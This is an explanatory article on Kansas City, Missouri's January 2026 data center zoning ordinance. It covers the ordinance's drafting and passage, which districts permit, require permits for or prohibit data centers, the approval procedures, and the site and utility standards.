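# Kansas City's 2026 zoning rules requiring approval for new data centers

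## What Kansas City changed in January 2026

Ordinance 251031 is a Kansas City, Missouri, zoning law that governs where developers may build data centers and what approval they need first. The city council passed it unanimously on 15 January 2026. Data centers had shared a zoning category with radio and television studios, and the ordinance made them an industrial use with their own section of the zoning code. Across much of the city, a developer now needs a special use permit or a rezoning before building one. A second new section covers "Large Format Uses", which are very large industrial buildings, including the biggest data centers. Data centers are still allowed in manufacturing districts, with new limits on noise and new minimum distances from the property line. Applicants everywhere must show that utilities can serve the site. *Kansas City just changed its zoning* (2026), from the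 local public radio station KCUR, calls this the first regulation of where data centers can go in the city. That is nearly right, though weaker rules from 2024 already applied to them.

### Data centers, small and very large

A data center is a building that houses servers, which store and process data for websites, businesses and AI systems. It also contains network equipment, cooling machinery and usually backup generators. The ordinance defines a data center as a building dedicated to storing, managing, processing or transmitting digital data.

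That definition fits buildings of very different sizes. The smaller ones include urban facilities where many customers rent space for their own machines (colocation centers) or where telecommunications companies connect their networks (carrier hotels). Des Moines, Iowa, lists both as typical of what its code calls a "minor" data center, one of no more than 10,000 square feet. Kansas City's urban data centers include one that fills the ground floor of a downtown building and another that occupies the former printing press of the *Kansas City Star* newspaper.

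A hyperscale data center is a very large one, often a campus, and usually for a single technology company. For example, the planning commission in Kansas City, Kansas, a separate city across the state line, endorsed a $12.6 billion project with six buildings and 1.8 million square feet of floor space on a 550-acre site, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Kansas City, Kansas, planning commission advances proposed $12.6B data center*. The project's floor area is 180 times that of the largest data center Des Moines classifies as "minor." In Kansas City, Missouri, the hyperscale campuses are in the Northland, the part of the city north of the Missouri River, where Meta's $1 billion complex was already partly in operation when the council voted.

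### How zoning works in Kansas City

Zoning divides a city into districts and sets what each may contain. Kansas City's zoning code, Chapter 88 of its ordinances, has residential (R), office (O), business (B), downtown (D) and manufacturing (M) districts, most of which have several grades. In a label such as R-7.5, the number indicates density, in this case about one home per 7,500 square feet of land. Missouri law requires zoning to follow a comprehensive plan. If a zoning change conflicts with the plan, the city must therefore amend the plan too, according to *This Week at City Hall* (2025), a University of Missouri–Kansas City newsletter.

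The code sorts activities into use categories. Each family of districts has a table that lists uses down the side and districts across the top. Zoneomics' *Kansas City City Zoning Code*, an online copy of the current text, contains all of these tables. A "P" means that the code permits the use as of right, an "S" that the use needs a special use permit, and a dash that the code prohibits it. The code also prohibits any use missing from the table. For example, an indoor theater with room for 150 to 499 people is prohibited in office districts and in B1, the smallest kind of neighborhood business district. It needs a special use permit in B2 and is permitted as of right in B3, a district meant for shopping centers and other larger buildings.

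The last column of each table points to "use standards", the extra conditions for a particular use. These apply equally to projects marked P and S, so a developer building "by right" must still meet every written standard. However, officials have no discretion to refuse plans that comply, and neighbors have no hearing at which to argue against them. The nearby city of Lawrence, Kansas, still treats data centers this way in its industrial districts, according to a review of the city's code in Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence could be a landing spot for data centers*.

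A special use permit allows one project at one site. Officials grant or refuse it after a review and a public hearing. In Kansas City, these cases go to the Board of Zoning Adjustment. The board has five regular members, all city residents, whom the mayor appoints with the council's consent, according to Zoneomics' *Administration and Enforcement*. The council, however, decides rezonings, which move land from one zoning district to another.

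Some projects need both a rezoning and a special use permit. On 13 January 2026, at the meeting where it advanced the data center ordinance, the council's Neighborhood Planning and Development Committee also considered 0.4 acres on Red Bud Drive, where the owner wanted a triplex. The land was zoned R-7.5, which does not allow multi-unit houses. The committee endorsed rezoning it to R-2.5, which allows them with a special use permit, according to tldrgov's summary of the meeting, *Neighborhood Planning and Development Committee* (2026). If the full council agreed, the owner would still have to apply for the permit. At the time, an 8,000-square-foot data center in a business district needed neither a rezoning nor a special use permit.

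### The old rules

Until the January vote, Kansas City's zoning code classified data centers as "communications service establishments". Zoneomics' *Terminology and Measurements*, a copy of the code from before the change, defines this category as broadcasting and "other information relay services" that work by electronic and telephonic means. It lists the typical uses as recording studios, television and radio studios, telecommunication service centers, data centers and telegraph offices. KCUR reported that the city had no zoning specific to data centers, which is true in the sense that they shared a category with these other uses.

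Accounts of what this meant in practice conflict. KCUR reported that developers could build data centers by right in nearly any part of the city, without public feedback or a council vote. Campaigners also wrote in an Action Network petition, *Tell City Council to require special use permits for all data centers*, that the zoning laws would "pretty much automatically approve" new ones. But in *Data, Dollars and Demand*, the television reporter Isabella Ledonne described the city as approving data centers case by case.

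In March 2024 the city council adopted Section 88-327, a set of use standards for communications service establishments, which Zoneomics' *Use Regulations* reproduces. The approval required depended on floor area. An establishment of 8,000 square feet or less needed no special approval under the section. One of more than 8,000 but less than 40,000 square feet needed a special use permit. One of 40,000 square feet or more needed the city's approval of a development plan covering the whole site and its buildings.

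These standards applied in office, business and downtown districts, and the residential table also refers to them. Manufacturing districts were apparently exempt, since their table in the Zoneomics copy permits communications service establishments as of right and does not mention Section 88-327. That table is current, but its recorded amendments do not include the 2024 ordinance, so the exemption probably predates January 2026.

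"By right" is therefore a fair description of the rules for small data centers in most of the city, and seemingly for data centers of any size in manufacturing districts. It does not fit a mid-sized facility downtown, which needed a special use permit from March 2024 on. It may not always hold in manufacturing districts either, because other parts of the code could still bring a large industrial project before the council. For example, the committee's 13 January agenda, as shown on tldrgov, also listed a development plan for about 60 acres in an M2 district.

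### Why a category for studios fitted badly

The council wrote Section 88-327 to open more districts to these establishments, on the ground that they had a "limited impact" on their neighbors. For a recording studio or a small server room this is reasonable. Such places are quiet and take up little space. The one harm the section identified was that they attract few pedestrians and so can deaden a shopping street. Part of the section accordingly kept them off the ground floor of any building within 50 feet of a street. (On this point the new rules look more lenient, since KCUR reports that a data center may now take up to half of the ground floor.)

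The section set no standards for a hyperscale campus's electricity use, water use or noise. Its highest size class began at 40,000 square feet, so a building of that size would have gone through the same procedure as a campus 45 times as large, like the one across the state line. On 6 January 2026 the city's chief environmental officer, Jensen Adams, told the council committee that local data centers consume six times as much energy as the city government, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive.

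The code lets the city planning and development director assign a use to the most similar category if it fits no category readily or seems to fit several. The old definition had already assigned data centers to a category, so this procedure did not apply to them. Under the procedure, the director weighs 13 considerations, including floor space, number of employees, vehicle trips and hours of operation. By most of these measures, a large data center is closer to a warehouse than to a studio. None of the 13 considerations mentions power or water, though the first, the general characteristics of the activity, is broad enough to include them.

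The ordinance also moved data centers from the commercial group of uses, which includes communications services, to the industrial group. The commercial group covers business services and sales to the public, while the industrial group includes the storage and distribution of goods in large quantities. City planners had come to see the biggest data centers as similar to those industrial uses. SpeakEasy KCMO's *KC Development Code Refresh*, the city's public consultation page, groups them with warehouses and distribution centers as facilities that use a lot of land and energy and employ few people for their size. The move affects, for example, how large a data center can be in B4, the heaviest of the business districts, where the code caps industrial establishments at 25,000 square feet and sets no equivalent cap for commercial ones.

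KC Data Center Watchdog, a group that opposes data center development in the area, had called the old category "outdated" in a newsletter quoted by Smart Cities Dive. The group has a stake in the issue, but the code supports its criticism of the classification, because rules written for tenants of ordinary buildings will not do much to govern a campus with the electricity demand of heavy industry.

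### How many data centers the city had

KCUR reported that Kansas City, Missouri, had about 30 data centers at the time of the vote, while Smart Cities Dive put the number at 36. Neither outlet gives a source or explains what it counted. The gap may come only from different counting methods, since a campus with several buildings might count once or several times, and a company's private server building might not count at all. There is no good reason to prefer either figure. Neither count shows how much of the city's data center capacity is in small urban buildings and how much is in the Northland campuses, which matters more for power and water use than the number of sites.

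### New rules without a moratorium

A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving a particular kind of project. Officials usually adopt one to give themselves time to study the subject and write new rules.

In January 2026, Kansas City changed its permanent code without first pausing applications, and left some of the study for afterward. A separate measure, Resolution 260075, directs the city manager to evaluate further policies on data centers' energy and water use and on the economic incentives they receive. New Orleans, by contrast, adopted a moratorium on 28 January while its planning commission evaluated zoning definitions and standards for data centers. Palmer (2026) reported in *Independence City Council will consider 180-day moratorium on data center, battery projects* that the council in neighboring Independence, Missouri, was considering a 180-day halt on new data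 centers and battery storage projects that July.

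## How the ordinance was drafted and passed

Ordinance 251031 began as a set of rules for all very large industrial buildings, including warehouses. City planners opened a first draft to public comment in June 2025. They revised it over the next seven months, while developers and residents criticized it for opposite reasons. Two days before the final vote, a council committee approved a substitute version that added a requirement about utilities.

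### A project on all large industrial buildings

The project came from the KC Spirit Playbook, Kansas City's recently adopted comprehensive plan, which recommends that the city assess the effects of Large Format Uses. Such buildings had become common on the agenda of the City Plan Commission, the appointed body that hears zoning cases first and advises the council. The city's consultation page on SpeakEasy KCMO lists five groups of concerns about them: the size of the sites, plain concrete buildings with few windows, locations close to new housing, truck traffic and demand on utilities. Only the last has much to do with data centers in particular, since the others apply equally to distribution warehouses.

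The public could review the draft from 10 June to 9 July 2025. Its standards applied to any industrial building of 300,000 square feet or more. They required a buffer between the building and nearby homes and better landscaping along public roads, and they limited the height and materials of fences. The draft also updated the definition of a data center. The city told residents that most of them would not notice the changes in daily life and that the rules would be flexible enough for projects to proceed.

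The Neighborhood Planning and Development Committee hears zoning ordinances before the full council votes. In June, it discussed an industrial designation for data centers while reviewing a land-use plan for the area around the airport. Council member Nathan Willett, who sits on the committee, favored creating one, according to the University of Missouri–Kansas City's City Hall newsletter.

The City Plan Commission first took up the draft on 16 July. Jennifer Reinhardt, the city planner in charge of the project, presented it with Brian Jackson of Wilson & Company, the city's consultant. The draft defined a Large Format Use as a large industrial facility with a "continuous building footprint" of at least 300,000 square feet. Only the ground a building covers would count, not its upper floors, and separate buildings on one campus apparently would not be added together. Large Format Uses could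 go only on certain kinds of major street, unless the planning director allowed an alternative.

The commission postponed its vote to 3 September so all its members could attend. Ben Robinson, the planning student who writes the UMKC newsletter, noted that the language presented that day did not seem to address public concerns about water and energy. Those concerns later became the main complaint against the ordinance.

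### The developers' objections

Planners issued a revised draft dated 5 September, and the commission heard the case again on 1 October. By then the proposal required a traffic impact study for each Large Format Use. It also prohibited noise, odors, dust, vibration and stray light that people could detect beyond the property line. Extra design standards applied within 100 feet of a residential or downtown district.

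Two people spoke against the ordinance, according to UMKC. Aaron Schmidt of Hunt Midwest, a development company, said his team had worked with Reinhardt's department on the wording, but he thought it still needed revision. He worried that the ordinance could make it harder for the city's businesses to attract investors. Jim McClure, who represented several developers, agreed and also objected that the ordinance would remove data centers from the uses allowed in R-80, a residential district for very large lots, while still allowing mines and large radio towers there.

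McClure had found a real inconsistency, since a mine is no quieter for its neighbors than a data center. However, the argument supports restricting mines as much as it supports allowing data centers. The change seems to have followed from the reclassification. When data centers left the old communications category, they lost whatever permission it gave them in residential districts. The planners did not need to amend the residential table, and the ordinance's title does not mention it.

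The developers got more time when the commission postponed its vote again, to 5 November. They do not appear to have got the change to R-80. KCUR reports that the final ordinance requires a rezoning or a special use permit for a data center in a residential district. None of the later changes the city has described was a concession to developers, though one reported change, a higher size threshold, would have suited warehouse builders.

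On 5 November the commission recommended approval "with condition". The city's notice of the vote does not include the condition. Six commissioners attended that meeting, according to UMKC.

### The residents' campaign

Residents were objecting to data centers before the council took up the ordinance. Most of the few comments on the September draft on the city's document-review site were about data centers, although the draft also covered warehouses and factories. One commenter on the City of Kansas City's *LFU Revised Code Amendment* (2025) asked for a pause of at least five years, a dedicated energy supply for each data center and an end to tax incentives. Another, from north of the river, complained that nobody had asked residents there.

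Two groups organized much of the opposition. KC Data Center Watchdog wanted to end data center development in the area and saw zoning as the means then available. Sunrise Movement Kansas City, a climate group, ran the Action Network letter campaign before the committee's January meeting. It made the narrower demand that every data center require a special use permit, so that the public could comment on each one. KCUR's *Kansas City officials denied a plan for downtown data center* (2026) describes how both groups continued to campaign after the ordinance passed.

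The committee held its hearing on 9 December. Dozens of people spoke, and Ledonne of the television station KSHB reported that council members had received thousands of emails and calls. Over the preceding weeks, hundreds of people had also asked Mayor Quinton Lucas to delay data center development. These totals are rough and partly reflect how well people were organized, because a letter campaign makes it easy to send many similar emails. The written testimony is a little more informative. KCUR counted more than 100 online submissions on the zoning change, and most asked for stricter rules.

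The requests included environmental impact assessments, annual reporting by data centers, and limits on their water and energy use. Reinhardt told the committee that the ordinance would not include these but that later amendments would address them, according to UMKC. In October the same committee had already endorsed a separate measure, Resolution 250887, which directed the city manager to review whether data centers should report their energy and water consumption each year. Mayor Pro Tem Ryana Parks-Shaw, who chairs the committee, presented the resolution, according to UMKC.

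Brooke Bowlin, a Watchdog organizer, told KSHB that data centers should have their own category of zoning. The draft had defined them as a separate use since July, but that definition did not by itself give residents a hearing. Bowlin's larger complaint, which Willett shared, was that residents had no chance to comment. At the December hearing, Willett said that a Wendy's on North Oak, a main road in the Northland, had drawn more public engagement than a billion-dollar data center. His comparison had some basis, since the City Plan Commission had also voted on the final plan for a Popeyes drive-through on North Oak at its 1 October meeting.

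Mayor Lucas wanted the ordinance to pass but also called for a broader discussion of utilities, especially the effect of data centers on energy rates. When Ledonne asked whether the city could expect more hyperscale data centers, Lucas replied that "the answer may be yes". The committee postponed its vote to 13 January. According to UMKC's account, the delay was for further revision and clarification, while Ledonne reported that members were waiting for more information about pending legislation and utility usage.

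### Would the change make building easier?

Ledonne's report on the December hearing also said that the new code could make it easier for companies to get data centers running. She said the proposal would handle data centers under industrial zoning, which is less demanding than special use review, and would not cap their water or energy use. She drew on Reinhardt's statement to the committee that the existing code did not address data centers, so the city was evaluating each case individually. If the city was reviewing every project, replacing that review with fixed standards could have helped developers.

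Contrary to Ledonne's reading, the final ordinance requires special approval in most of the city. Data centers need a rezoning or a special use permit in rural, residential, neighborhood and retail districts, according to KCUR. Ledonne's reading fits best in manufacturing districts, where data centers are still permitted. But the old code seems to have permitted them there as of right too, so the "industrial" label did not spare developers a special use process, and they now have new obligations.

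The new rules may be looser on one point than the 2024 standards they replaced. KCUR reports that smaller data centers are still allowed in heavy business areas and that bigger ones need a special use permit. Under the 2024 standards, mid-sized data centers there already needed such a permit, and the new rules may let some of them go ahead without one.

Ledonne was right about water and energy, since the ordinance still does not limit the use of either. Her description of the approval process may have fit the December draft better than the final law. The committee postponed the vote partly to revise the text, and Sunrise was still demanding special use permits in January. However, the December draft already amended the use tables that determine where a developer needs a permit in business, downtown and manufacturing districts, and the city's description of the January changes does not mention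 permits. At least some of the permit requirements were therefore probably already in the December draft.

### The January substitute

At the committee's meeting on 6 January, the environmental officer Jensen Adams compared data centers' energy use with the city government's and discussed Kansas City's 2022 climate plan. He said that data centers' effect on the plan's goals would depend partly on how clean the electricity grid becomes. It would also depend on whether data centers speed up the adoption of clean energy, for example by installing batteries that help meet peaks in demand, according to Smart Cities Dive.

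The committee approved a substitute version of the ordinance on 13 January. According to the city's summary on SpeakEasy KCMO, the main addition was a requirement that every applicant for a data center or Large Format Use demonstrate adequate utility service when applying. In practice, applicants need a "will-serve letter", in which a utility confirms that it has the capacity to supply the project and intends to do so. The requirement responds to the worry about overloaded infrastructure but does little for residents who fear higher bills, because a utility with plenty of capacity may still need to raise its rates.

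The clerk's records show a second change. In tldrgov's copies of the agendas, the substitute's title (13 January) matches the ordinance's original title (9 December) except for an added phrase about amending the definition of communications service establishments. If data centers had stayed on that definition's list of typical uses, they would have belonged to two categories, and a developer could have argued for the more convenient one. The planners had always intended to separate the categories, so the amendment looks like the correction of a drafting gap, not a change of policy.

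### The size threshold

The threshold for Large Format Uses was 300,000 square feet in the summer 2025 drafts and 500,000 in KCUR's report on the council vote, so it apparently rose in between. The clerk's titles do not include square footage, so they do not show when it changed. Planners could have raised it in the revised September draft, through the City Plan Commission's November condition, or in the January substitute. The city's summary of the substitute does not mention the change, and the accounts of the hearings give no reason for it.

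There is some doubt about the 500,000-square-foot threshold KCUR reported. The city's consultation page gives 300,000 as the proposed threshold but describes Large Format Uses in general as facilities that "often exceed 500,000 square feet", so KCUR may have mistaken a typical size for the legal limit. A real change seems more likely, because KCUR was explicit that data centers below 500,000 square feet are in one category and larger ones in another.

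The difference matters most for warehouses and factories. A 400,000-square-foot warehouse would have been a Large Format Use under the summer draft, but would be exempt from those standards with a threshold of 500,000. A data center of the same size would still have to meet the separate data center standards. How the city measures size could matter as much as the threshold itself. The six buildings planned in Kansas City, Kansas, average 300,000 square feet of floor space. If they were single-story buildings of equal size, each would just meet the summer threshold but fall far short of the reported 500,000.

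### The council vote

The full council took up the ordinance on 15 January. It first waived charter requirements for the items that committees had just advanced, which allowed a final vote two days after the committee's. The clerk's entry in tldrgov's *Council* (2026) lists the ordinance as "Passed as Substituted", so the council enacted the January version rather than the one the City Plan Commission had reviewed.

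Eric Bunch, the committee's vice chair, told KCUR that the ordinance dealt with where and how a developer could build a data center. He called it "just one step" and said the council wanted more detail on environmental effects. Willett said the new process would give residents more input on future data centers. He also wanted more scrutiny of Port KC, the port authority, which can grant developers large tax breaks without public approval.

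One of the few submissions against the ordinance came from Justin Murray, an architect at Bell/Knott & Associates, a firm that specializes in building data centers. Murray argued that the rules would not reduce demand for data centers and could send developers elsewhere, depriving Kansas City of construction jobs and tax revenue. He also doubted that zoning would do much to reduce energy or water consumption. Murray's firm has an obvious interest, but his last criticism overlaps with that of the campaigners, who wanted direct limits on water use.

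The council left that question to the study it ordered on 29 January in Resolution 260075, which Willett co-sponsored, according to UMKC. The city manager must also evaluate how data centers affect local economic growth and what consumers pay for water and electricity.

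## Where data centers may be built and who decides

Since January 2026, Kansas City's zoning code has permitted data centers as of right in manufacturing districts. It requires a special use permit for them in the heaviest business district and in two of the three downtown districts. It prohibits them in residential districts and in the lighter office and business districts, where a developer would first have to persuade the city council to rezone the land. These rules appear in the use tables of the City of Kansas City's *Base Zoning Districts*, part of the current code, and conflict in several places with press accounts of the vote.

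### What counts as a data center

The new definition of a data center is in Section 88-805-05-H, among the industrial uses. UMKC reported in December that it covers a building dedicated to handling digital data, along with "support equipment related to digital data operations". The definition has no minimum size. Under the 2024 standards, an 8,000-square-foot data center in a business district needed no special approval. The code now prohibits the same building in most business districts and requires a permit for it in B4, the heaviest business district.

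The word "dedicated" excludes a company's own server room. According to Zoneomics, the code allows accessory uses alongside the main use of a property. An accessory use must be smaller than and secondary to the main use, serve the building's occupants, and be customary for that kind of building. The city planning and development director decides whether a use qualifies. An insurance company's servers on one floor of its headquarters would probably qualify, but a floor that a landlord rents to outside companies for their servers probably would not.

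The rented floor is harder to classify because the definition describes a whole building, and the City of Kansas City's *Introductory Provisions* require a literal reading of the code. However, the ground-floor limit that KCUR reported would make little sense if a data center always filled its building, so the city presumably applies the category to parts of buildings too.

### When a data center becomes a Large Format Use

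A Large Format Use is an industrial building above a set size, probably the 500,000 square feet reported by KCUR. The summer 2025 drafts set the threshold at 300,000. KCUR treated these buildings and smaller data centers as separate categories.

The use tables have no row for Large Format Uses. A single row covers data centers of every size and refers to both new sections of the code, 88-339 for data centers and 88-353 for Large Format Uses. The rows for most kinds of manufacturing, recycling and warehousing also refer to Section 88-353. A very large data center is therefore still classified as a data center, but it must also meet the standards in Section 88-353. The same table entry determines whether a data center needs a special use permit, regardless of its size.

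How the city measures size is less certain. The July 2025 draft counted one "continuous building footprint", and no later account describes a different measure, although KCUR's word "projects" could also mean a whole campus. If the council kept the footprint test, a developer could stay out of the category by building upward. A three-story data center with 200,000 square feet on each floor has 600,000 square feet of floor space but a footprint of 200,000. A developer could also split the project, since two separate buildings of 300,000 square feet would each fall below the reported threshold. Neither method would work if the council adopted a test based on a project's total floor area.

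In manufacturing districts, however, each lot may have only one principal building "unless otherwise approved", so a developer who split a project into smaller buildings would have to get that approval or divide the land into several lots, which can also require a council vote. On 13 January, for example, the council's planning committee advanced plats (maps that divide land into lots) for a townhouse development and two commercial sites, according to tldrgov. The smaller buildings would avoid the Large Format Use standards, but they would still have to meet the data center standards and would need the same approval for the use.

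### The rules in each district

| District | Data centers | Who decides whether the use is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Residential (R-80 to R-0.3) | Prohibited | Council, through a rezoning |
| Rural (AG-R) | Prohibited, according to KCUR | Council, through a rezoning |
| Office and lighter business (O, B1, B2, B3) | Prohibited | Council, through a rezoning |
| Heavy business (B4) | Special use permit, up to 25,000 square feet | Board of Zoning Adjustment |
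| Downtown core and mixed-use (DC, DX) | Special use permit | Board of Zoning Adjustment |
| Downtown residential (DR) | Apparently prohibited | Council, through a rezoning |
| Manufacturing (M1 to M4) | Permitted as of right | Already settled by the code |
| Master-planned development | Depends on the approved plan | Council, when it approves the district |

The code prohibits data centers in residential districts because the residential use table does not list them. The city can grant a special use permit only for a use that the table marks "S", so a permit could not take the place of a rezoning for an ordinary building in these districts, although KCUR reported that a permit could replace a rezoning. The rural district is less clear, but the ordinance probably did not create a permit route there either, because its title mentions changes only to the business, downtown and manufacturing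 tables.

Historic buildings are an exception. In each family of districts in the tables, a special use permit can allow a designated landmark to be reused in a way the district would otherwise prohibit. Zoneomics shows that this covers buildings on the National Register of Historic Places, local landmarks and some older buildings whose renovation earned a federal tax credit. In principle, a historic school in a residential neighborhood could become a data center without a rezoning.

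**Business districts.** The code prohibits data centers in the office district and in B1, B2 and B3, where businesses range from corner shops to shopping centers. In B4, all data centers need a special use permit, including the smaller ones that seemed exempt in KCUR's report. This is stricter than the 2024 standards, which let the smallest data centers open in B4 without special approval.

The 25,000-square-foot limit on industrial establishments in B4 now also applies to data centers. The limit would hold even if another section of the code allowed a larger building, because the stricter provision controls when two conflict. B4 also has special rules for the Country Club Plaza, a shopping district. The table prohibits warehouses and most manufacturing there but not data centers, which can still apply for a permit. The omission may be an oversight.

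The zoning code's use table requires a special use permit for data centers in the downtown core (DC) and downtown mixed-use (DX) districts. The entry for the downtown residential district (DR) is blank. The code prohibits uses that are missing from the table or marked with a dash, but that rule doesn't mention blank entries. However, the code also forbids any use that a district does not permit, so data centers are most likely prohibited in DR.

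KCUR reports that only small data centers may be built downtown. The table sets no maximum size, so "small" probably means below the Large Format Use threshold, which still allows a substantial building. In DC-15, the densest downtown zoning, a building's floor space can be 15 times the area of its lot, with no height limit, so 500,000 square feet would fit on about three-quarters of an acre.

The table permits data centers as of right in all four manufacturing districts, M1 to M4. An indoor warehouse needs a special use permit if it is next to a park, boulevard or parkway and within 150 feet of it, but a data center in the same place does not.

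KCUR also lists master-planned developments among the places where data centers are still permitted. A master-planned development is a district with its own plan, which the council creates through a rezoning. A data center can go there if the plan provides for one, but the project will already have needed a public meeting and a council vote, so it is not allowed by right in the usual sense.

**Overlay districts** add a second set of rules to an area and can prohibit uses that the base district allows, according to the City of Kansas City's *Overlay and Special Purpose Districts*. If the two sets of rules conflict, the overlay's rules apply. Existing overlays cover parts of Main Street, Troost Avenue and Independence Boulevard, among other areas. The council could use a new overlay to keep data centers out of a particular industrial area without changing the rules for the whole city.

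### The route that remains by right

Kansas City's code still permits data centers in manufacturing districts without a special use permit, as long as they meet its written standards, including limits on noise. KCUR's article also reports that they are permitted there, although one of its photo captions states that all data centers must now go through the city council or get a special permit.

The use tables do not require a council vote, but a large project may still need a development plan, which shows the layout of the whole site. For example, the industrial project planned for about 60 acres of M2 land, which was on the committee's January agenda, needed a council vote even though it was in a manufacturing district. This probably explains why Smart Cities Dive reported that larger data centers require council approval, and why KCUR expected the council to make the final decision on most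 of them.

When the council considers a rezoning, it decides whether the land should be used for a data center at all. In a manufacturing district, the code already allows data centers, and the council reviews the development plan. Residents can still object to the roads, layout or buffers in that plan, but they have a weaker case against the data center itself.

A data center could still need a permit because of its power supply. The code classifies high-voltage substations and utility-scale power plants as major utilities, according to Zoneomics, and these need a special use permit even in manufacturing districts. A hyperscale campus may well need a substation. The developer could argue that a substation serving only the campus is part of the data center's "support equipment" and needs no separate permit, and the planning director would decide whether it qualifies.

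The public therefore has the clearest right to a hearing on smaller data centers, in B4 and downtown. Its right is weaker for the largest data centers, which tend to go on open land near highways, as SpeakEasy KCMO notes of Large Format Uses in general. There is a reasonable case for this, since manufacturing districts exist to keep heavy uses away from homes. But campaigners wanted a hearing on every data center, which the rules do not provide.

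### From filing to hearing

Kansas City's *Review and Approval Procedures* set out steps that apply to rezonings, development plans and special use permits. The city encourages every developer to consult its planning staff before applying, and requires this for some applications. The developer then files the application with a fee and, for a data center, proof that utilities can serve the site. Staff have five working days to decide whether the application is complete. If it is not, the developer has 60 days to correct it before the city considers it withdrawn.

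The next step is a public meeting, separate from the official hearing. If only one registered neighborhood or civic organization covers the site, the developer must notify it within seven days of filing and offer to let it host. The group has 10 days to reply. If several groups cover the site, or none does, the developer hosts the meeting.

The meeting must take place at least a week before the first hearing and normally outside business hours. It can be online. An in-person meeting cannot be in the developer's office or a private home and should usually be within three miles of the site. The developer must mail invitations at least 10 days ahead to the area's registered groups and to everyone who owns property within 300 feet.

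The city announces the official hearing in a newspaper at least 15 days in advance and mails notices to the same groups and nearby owners at least 13 days in advance. Downtown, a 300-foot radius can include the owners of many offices and apartments. Around a large industrial site, it may include only a few landowners, although truck traffic and noise can affect people much farther away. Residents near such sites may depend on a registered neighborhood group to learn about a project in time.

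Planning staff review the application and write a report for the hearing. A special use permit application then goes to the Board of Zoning Adjustment. A rezoning application goes to the City Plan Commission for a recommendation and then to the council's Neighborhood Planning and Development Committee. Speakers at the committee's January meeting had two minutes each and could take part by video. The full council then takes the final vote, which can follow within days.

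These general rules set no deadline for a decision, but the notice periods create a minimum wait. The earliest hearing is 34 days after filing if the developer and a neighborhood group both take all the time they are allowed, and it could be as early as 17 days if they reply immediately. A council decision then adds at least two more meetings. Some cases take far longer. For example, the development plan for the 60 acres of M2 land has a 2024 case number and was still unresolved in January 2026.

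### Who grants a special use permit

The Board of Zoning Adjustment, not the city council, decides whether a data center gets a special use permit. In Zoneomics' copy of the use regulations, the board approves new uses for historic buildings, sets conditions for permits and renews permits for halfway houses. KCUR's statement that the council will give most data centers final approval is therefore wrong for projects that need only a special use permit. Those projects get a public hearing, but the mayor's appointees on the board decide them, and no elected official votes. A project that also needs rezoning must still go to the council.

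The applicant must show that the project meets the approval criteria in Section 88-525. Compliance with the written standards is necessary but does not guarantee a permit. The code's rules for some schools, churches and other civic uses in lower-density residential districts show the kind of judgment involved. These uses need a special use permit, which depends on findings that they will not materially damage the use of neighboring property, endanger public health or safety, or clash with the general character of the district. Those findings do not apply directly to data centers.

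The board can also approve a project with conditions. A condition must address a problem that the project creates or worsens, and it must be roughly proportional to the project's impact. For example, the board could probably require quieter cooling equipment, but not a contribution to an unrelated park. It might be able to limit water use if the data center would strain the local supply, even though the ordinance sets no such limit.

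Missouri's zoning statute gives an aggrieved person 30 days to ask the circuit court to review a decision by this kind of board. Aggrieved people include a developer who loses and a neighbor with a sufficient stake in the outcome.

### Three invented projects

Suppose a company wants to put a 40,000-square-foot data center on several floors of an existing office building in the downtown DX district. The project is far below the Large Format Use threshold, but it still needs a special use permit. The company would have to hold the public meeting and then convince the Board of Zoning Adjustment to grant the permit. If the building is close to the street, the data center could use no more than half of the ground floor. Under the 2024 standards, a project of exactly this size needed approval of a development plan instead.

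A few blocks away, in the downtown residential district, the company would instead need a rezoning unless the building qualified for the historic exception. In DX, it could not avoid the permit by calling the servers an accessory use, unless they mainly served the building's own occupants.

A 200,000-square-foot data center in a heavy business (B4) district would be eight times the district's 25,000-square-foot limit for an industrial establishment. A special use permit would not lift the limit, because a project with a permit must still comply with the rest of the code. The developer probably could not avoid the limit by counting the building as eight separate establishments, because the code defines a data center as a building, not as one tenant's space within it.

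The developer could reduce the project to 25,000 square feet and apply for a permit, or ask the council to rezone the land. Rezoning it to M1 would make the data center a permitted use and remove the 25,000-square-foot limit. It would also allow warehouses and other M1 uses on the site if the data center were never built. The council might therefore prefer a master-planned development, which ties the rezoning to a plan for the site. If either rezoning conflicted with the city's comprehensive plan, the council would also have to amend that plan.

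A 600,000-square-foot data center in a manufacturing district would cover almost 14 acres if built on a single story. It would be a Large Format Use whether the threshold is 300,000 or 500,000 square feet, so it would have to meet both sets of standards. It would not need a special use permit or a rezoning, but a project this large would probably need a development plan, which would lead to a public meeting and possibly a council vote. It might also need a permit for a substation.

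If the developer divided the project into three buildings of 200,000 square feet each, none would be a Large Format Use at either threshold under a footprint test. The developer would need separate lots or permission to put several main buildings on one lot. The data center standards would still apply to each building, and the use would still be permitted as of right.

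## Site standards and proof of water and power supply

A developer who needs no permit for a data center must still meet the standards in Section 88-339 and, for a Large Format Use, Section 88-353. UMKC's report on the committee hearing of 9 December 2025 describes most of the physical standards as they stood five weeks before the council vote. The city's summary of later changes mentions only the utility requirement, so most of these standards probably became law, though their wording may have changed.

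| Standard | Applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Utility service | All data centers and Large Format Uses | Proof of adequate service with the application |
| Noise | Large Format Uses, and apparently all data centers in manufacturing districts | Nothing detectable past the property line (December draft) |
| Odor, dust, vibration, stray light | Large Format Uses | Nothing detectable past the property line (December draft) |
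| Distance from the property line | Apparently all data centers in manufacturing districts | A minimum distance |
| Buffers | Large Format Uses | Space between homes or public uses and loading bays, outdoor storage or machinery |
| Traffic | Large Format Uses | A traffic impact study |
| Building design | Large Format Uses within 100 feet of a residential or downtown district | Extra design standards |
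| Ground floor | Data centers in buildings close to a street | No more than half of the floor |

It is not entirely clear which data centers the noise and distance rules cover. UMKC describes the rules on noise, buffers, traffic and design as standards for Large Format Uses. KCUR reported noise limits and minimum distances from the property line for data centers in manufacturing districts, without restricting them to the largest ones, which suggests that smaller data centers are covered too. If KCUR was describing Section 88-353, however, a 200,000-square-foot data center could be exempt from both requirements.

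### Noise at the property line

Data centers make noise day and night because their servers need constant cooling. Backup generators add to it during power cuts and routine tests.

The December draft would ban any data center noise detectable beyond the property line, which is very strict on paper. Even a faint hum that bothered nobody would be a violation. The code is more lenient with home businesses, which may not make noise that "unreasonably interferes" with anyone's enjoyment of their residence, according to Zoneomics. Their neighbors therefore have to tolerate some noise.

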